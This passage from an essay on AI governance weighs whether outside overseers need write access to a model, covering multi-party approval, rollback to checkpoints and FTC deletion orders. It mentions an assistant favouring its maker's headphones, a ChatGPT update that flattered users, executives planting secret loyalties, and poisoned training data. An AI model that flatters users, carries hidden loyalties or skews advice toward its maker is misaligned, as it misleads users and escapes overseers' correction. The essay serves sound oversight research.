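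This objection applies to credentials that work alone. If a change requires both an employee's key and an overseer's, an attacker has to steal two keys instead of one, so adding the overseer makes the model safer.

Write access also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a fault, and careful records may not solve this. For example, the inspector might edit the assistant in March and Larkspur might update it in April. If in May it starts recommending a headset with a battery that catches fire, Larkspur could test four copies: one with neither change, one with only the edit, one with only the update, and one with both. If only the last copy recommends the headset, neither change caused the fault alone, and the inspector and Larkspur would each have a reasonable defence if an injured customer blamed them.

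### Auditing one's own work

Another objection to write access is the self-review threat, a term from the international ethics code for accountants. It is the danger that accountants won't properly evaluate their own or their firm's earlier work when a new judgement relies on it.

Suppose Larkspur's inspector retrains the assistant to stop favouring the company's headphones, then audits it a year later. If the retraining made the assistant worse at warning shoppers about faulty products, the inspector would have to admit their own mistake to report the problem candidly. Even an honest inspector might miss it, because they may not test for something they failed to consider when making the change.

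Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other services. Andersen had also taken over some of Enron's internal auditing. Congress responded by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Among other restrictions, the Act bars a public company's auditor from designing the company's financial information systems, keeping its books, valuing its assets for the accounts, running its internal audit or acting as its management. The auditor may still provide tax services if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

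The ban on acting as management is the closest parallel to write access, because deciding how a product should behave is a manager's job. But the Act doesn't stop a company from buying these services from a different accounting firm. By the same logic, an outsider could repair Larkspur's assistant as long as someone else audited it. The self-review threat is therefore a reason to keep the two jobs separate, but it doesn't settle whether outsiders should ever have write access.

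It is also unclear how much harm self-review did before 2002. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between such fees and auditors' warnings that a company might fail. Both studies measured fees, which can make an auditor reluctant to lose a client even when it has none of its own work to defend.

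### A duty to make the change or explain the refusal

Several arrangements give outsiders some influence over changes without letting them edit the served model.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who carries it out | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or explain | Overseer | Developer | Developer, by publishing its reasons |
| Approval by several parties | Developer's staff | Developer's staff, after the required approvals | Any approver whose consent is essential |
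| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Whoever shows that an agreed condition has occurred | Developer | A referee who finds that it has not occurred |
| Deletion order | Regulator | Developer | A court, if the developer contests the order |

Under the first arrangement, the inspector asks for a specific change and Larkspur must either make it or publish its reasons for refusing by a deadline. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has a similar arrangement with the Department of Transportation. The department has 90 days to tell the board whether it will adopt a recommendation fully, partly or not at all. It must explain any refusal, and the board makes the reply public.

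This is steering under the working test, since the only harm to Larkspur comes from people learning its reasons. The arrangement works best when the reasons can be checked. The inspector can test "removing this line would make our battery advice less accurate", but not "We take fairness seriously". The arrangement does little against a leader with something to hide, who can give a false reason. A developer also can't safely publish its reasons for leaving a security flaw open.

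### Approval by several parties

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise any change to the training data and any release of a new model. Logs would record who approved the release, how the model was tested and how it was meant to behave. Someone independent would then verify that the released model matched the authorised checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne present these measures as an organisational control, so the approvers could all be employees.

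The number of approvals required strongly affects how often harmful changes get through and harmless ones are blocked. Suppose each of three approvers misses a harmful change 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a harmless one 5% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Requiring all three approvals would let through 0.8% of harmful changes and block about 14% of harmless ones. Requiring only one would let through about 49% of harmful changes and block about 0.01% of harmless ones.

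| Approvals required | Harmful changes approved | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver only | 20% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring two approvals out of three, which otherwise looks like a good compromise, can fail when the chief executive proposes the change. If two of the approvers are employees who fear for their jobs, a harmful change can pass every time. When the third approver is an outsider whose consent is required, the change passes only if the outsider misses it, which happens 20% of the time.

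But an approver whose consent is required can use it to bargain. The inspector could hold up an unrelated security update until Larkspur deleted the line about headphones. That would be command under the working test, even though the inspector's key can't change a weight by itself. One way to limit this is to have the outsider certify only that the log describes the change accurately and that Larkspur has hidden nothing from the other approvers. The outsider could then block a secret change, but couldn't block a declared one just because they disliked it.

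Even honest approvers can miss things. Their approval of a collection of billions of documents gives little assurance that 250 of them aren't malicious. Approval also takes time, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would slow developers down enough to discourage the industry from adopting them.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers already withdraw updates that go wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and three days later it began returning to the previous version. An agreement could require a developer to withdraw an update when an outsider proves that something specific has gone wrong.

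Before releasing a new assistant, Larkspur would name the earlier checkpoint and give the inspector its hash. They would agree on a condition, such as the assistant choosing Larkspur's headphones more than 1,200 times in 2,000 new questions. If the inspector found that the condition was met, a second tester would repeat the count. Larkspur would have 48 hours to challenge the result before a referee both sides had accepted, and if it lost, its engineers would restore the earlier version. An assistant that chose between the two brands at random would pick Larkspur between about 956 and 1,044 times in 95% of tests, so it would be very unlikely to pass 1,200 by chance.

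Once the condition occurs, Larkspur can't refuse without breaking the agreement, so this is a form of command, but a narrow one that Larkspur agreed to beforehand. The inspector can't insert a new answer about headphones or anything else, because the only alternative is a model that Larkspur built.

The earlier checkpoint may have faults too, including security flaws that the new version fixed. If an executive planted a secret loyalty before the earlier checkpoint was saved, restoring that checkpoint won't remove it. An older copy might be free of the loyalty, if the developer has kept one. To help trace tampering, Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing a snapshot at every training step, but they expect this to create major storage problems. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and training has 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 100,000 terabytes. Keeping just the released versions would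 take far less space, 10 terabytes for ten releases, and would be enough for most cases where a developer needs to restore an earlier version.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can order a model deleted, the most drastic change, without access to its weights. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data deceptively, to delete the data and any algorithms that originated from it. The legal review site Jotwell treats this as the first use of the remedy.

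The FTC's case against Everalbum shows how such an order works. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. According to the FTC (2021), it also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information, such as images of their faces. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The company settled rather than fight the case, and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models.

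The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the models, and Everalbum's staff did so without any FTC official needing access to the company's systems. A contractor who installs updates for Larkspur is in the opposite position, with write access to the assistant but no right to decide what goes into the updates. Technical write access and the authority to order changes are therefore separate powers, and a developer that denies an overseer write access may still have to make changes the overseer orders.

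Because the FTC never handled the weights, it had to rely on the company to carry out the order. The order let FTC staff demand records, interview willing employees and pose as customers. These methods might not reveal a copy of the weights on someone's hard drive, so enforcement depends heavily on people's fear of a perjury charge.

Deletion can also be out of proportion to the violation. The FTC's 2022 settlement with the weight-loss app Kurbo required it to delete models as well as pay a $1.5 million penalty, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that there were no allegations about its use of such models. For a frontier model, the words "in part" could force a developer to delete years of work because of a tiny fraction of the training data, and every business that had built a service on it would lose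 access to the model. Wilf-Townsend argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024) that deletion would probably be disproportionate and unlawful in cases such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Regulators can also change their minds. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI wrote product reviews. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* links this to a White House instruction to review orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC could reverse its decision because the order had not destroyed a model, whereas a deletion would have been permanent. Where the evidence is disputed, a regulator could instead order the developer to take the model out of service and leave a sealed copy with a court until the appeals are over.
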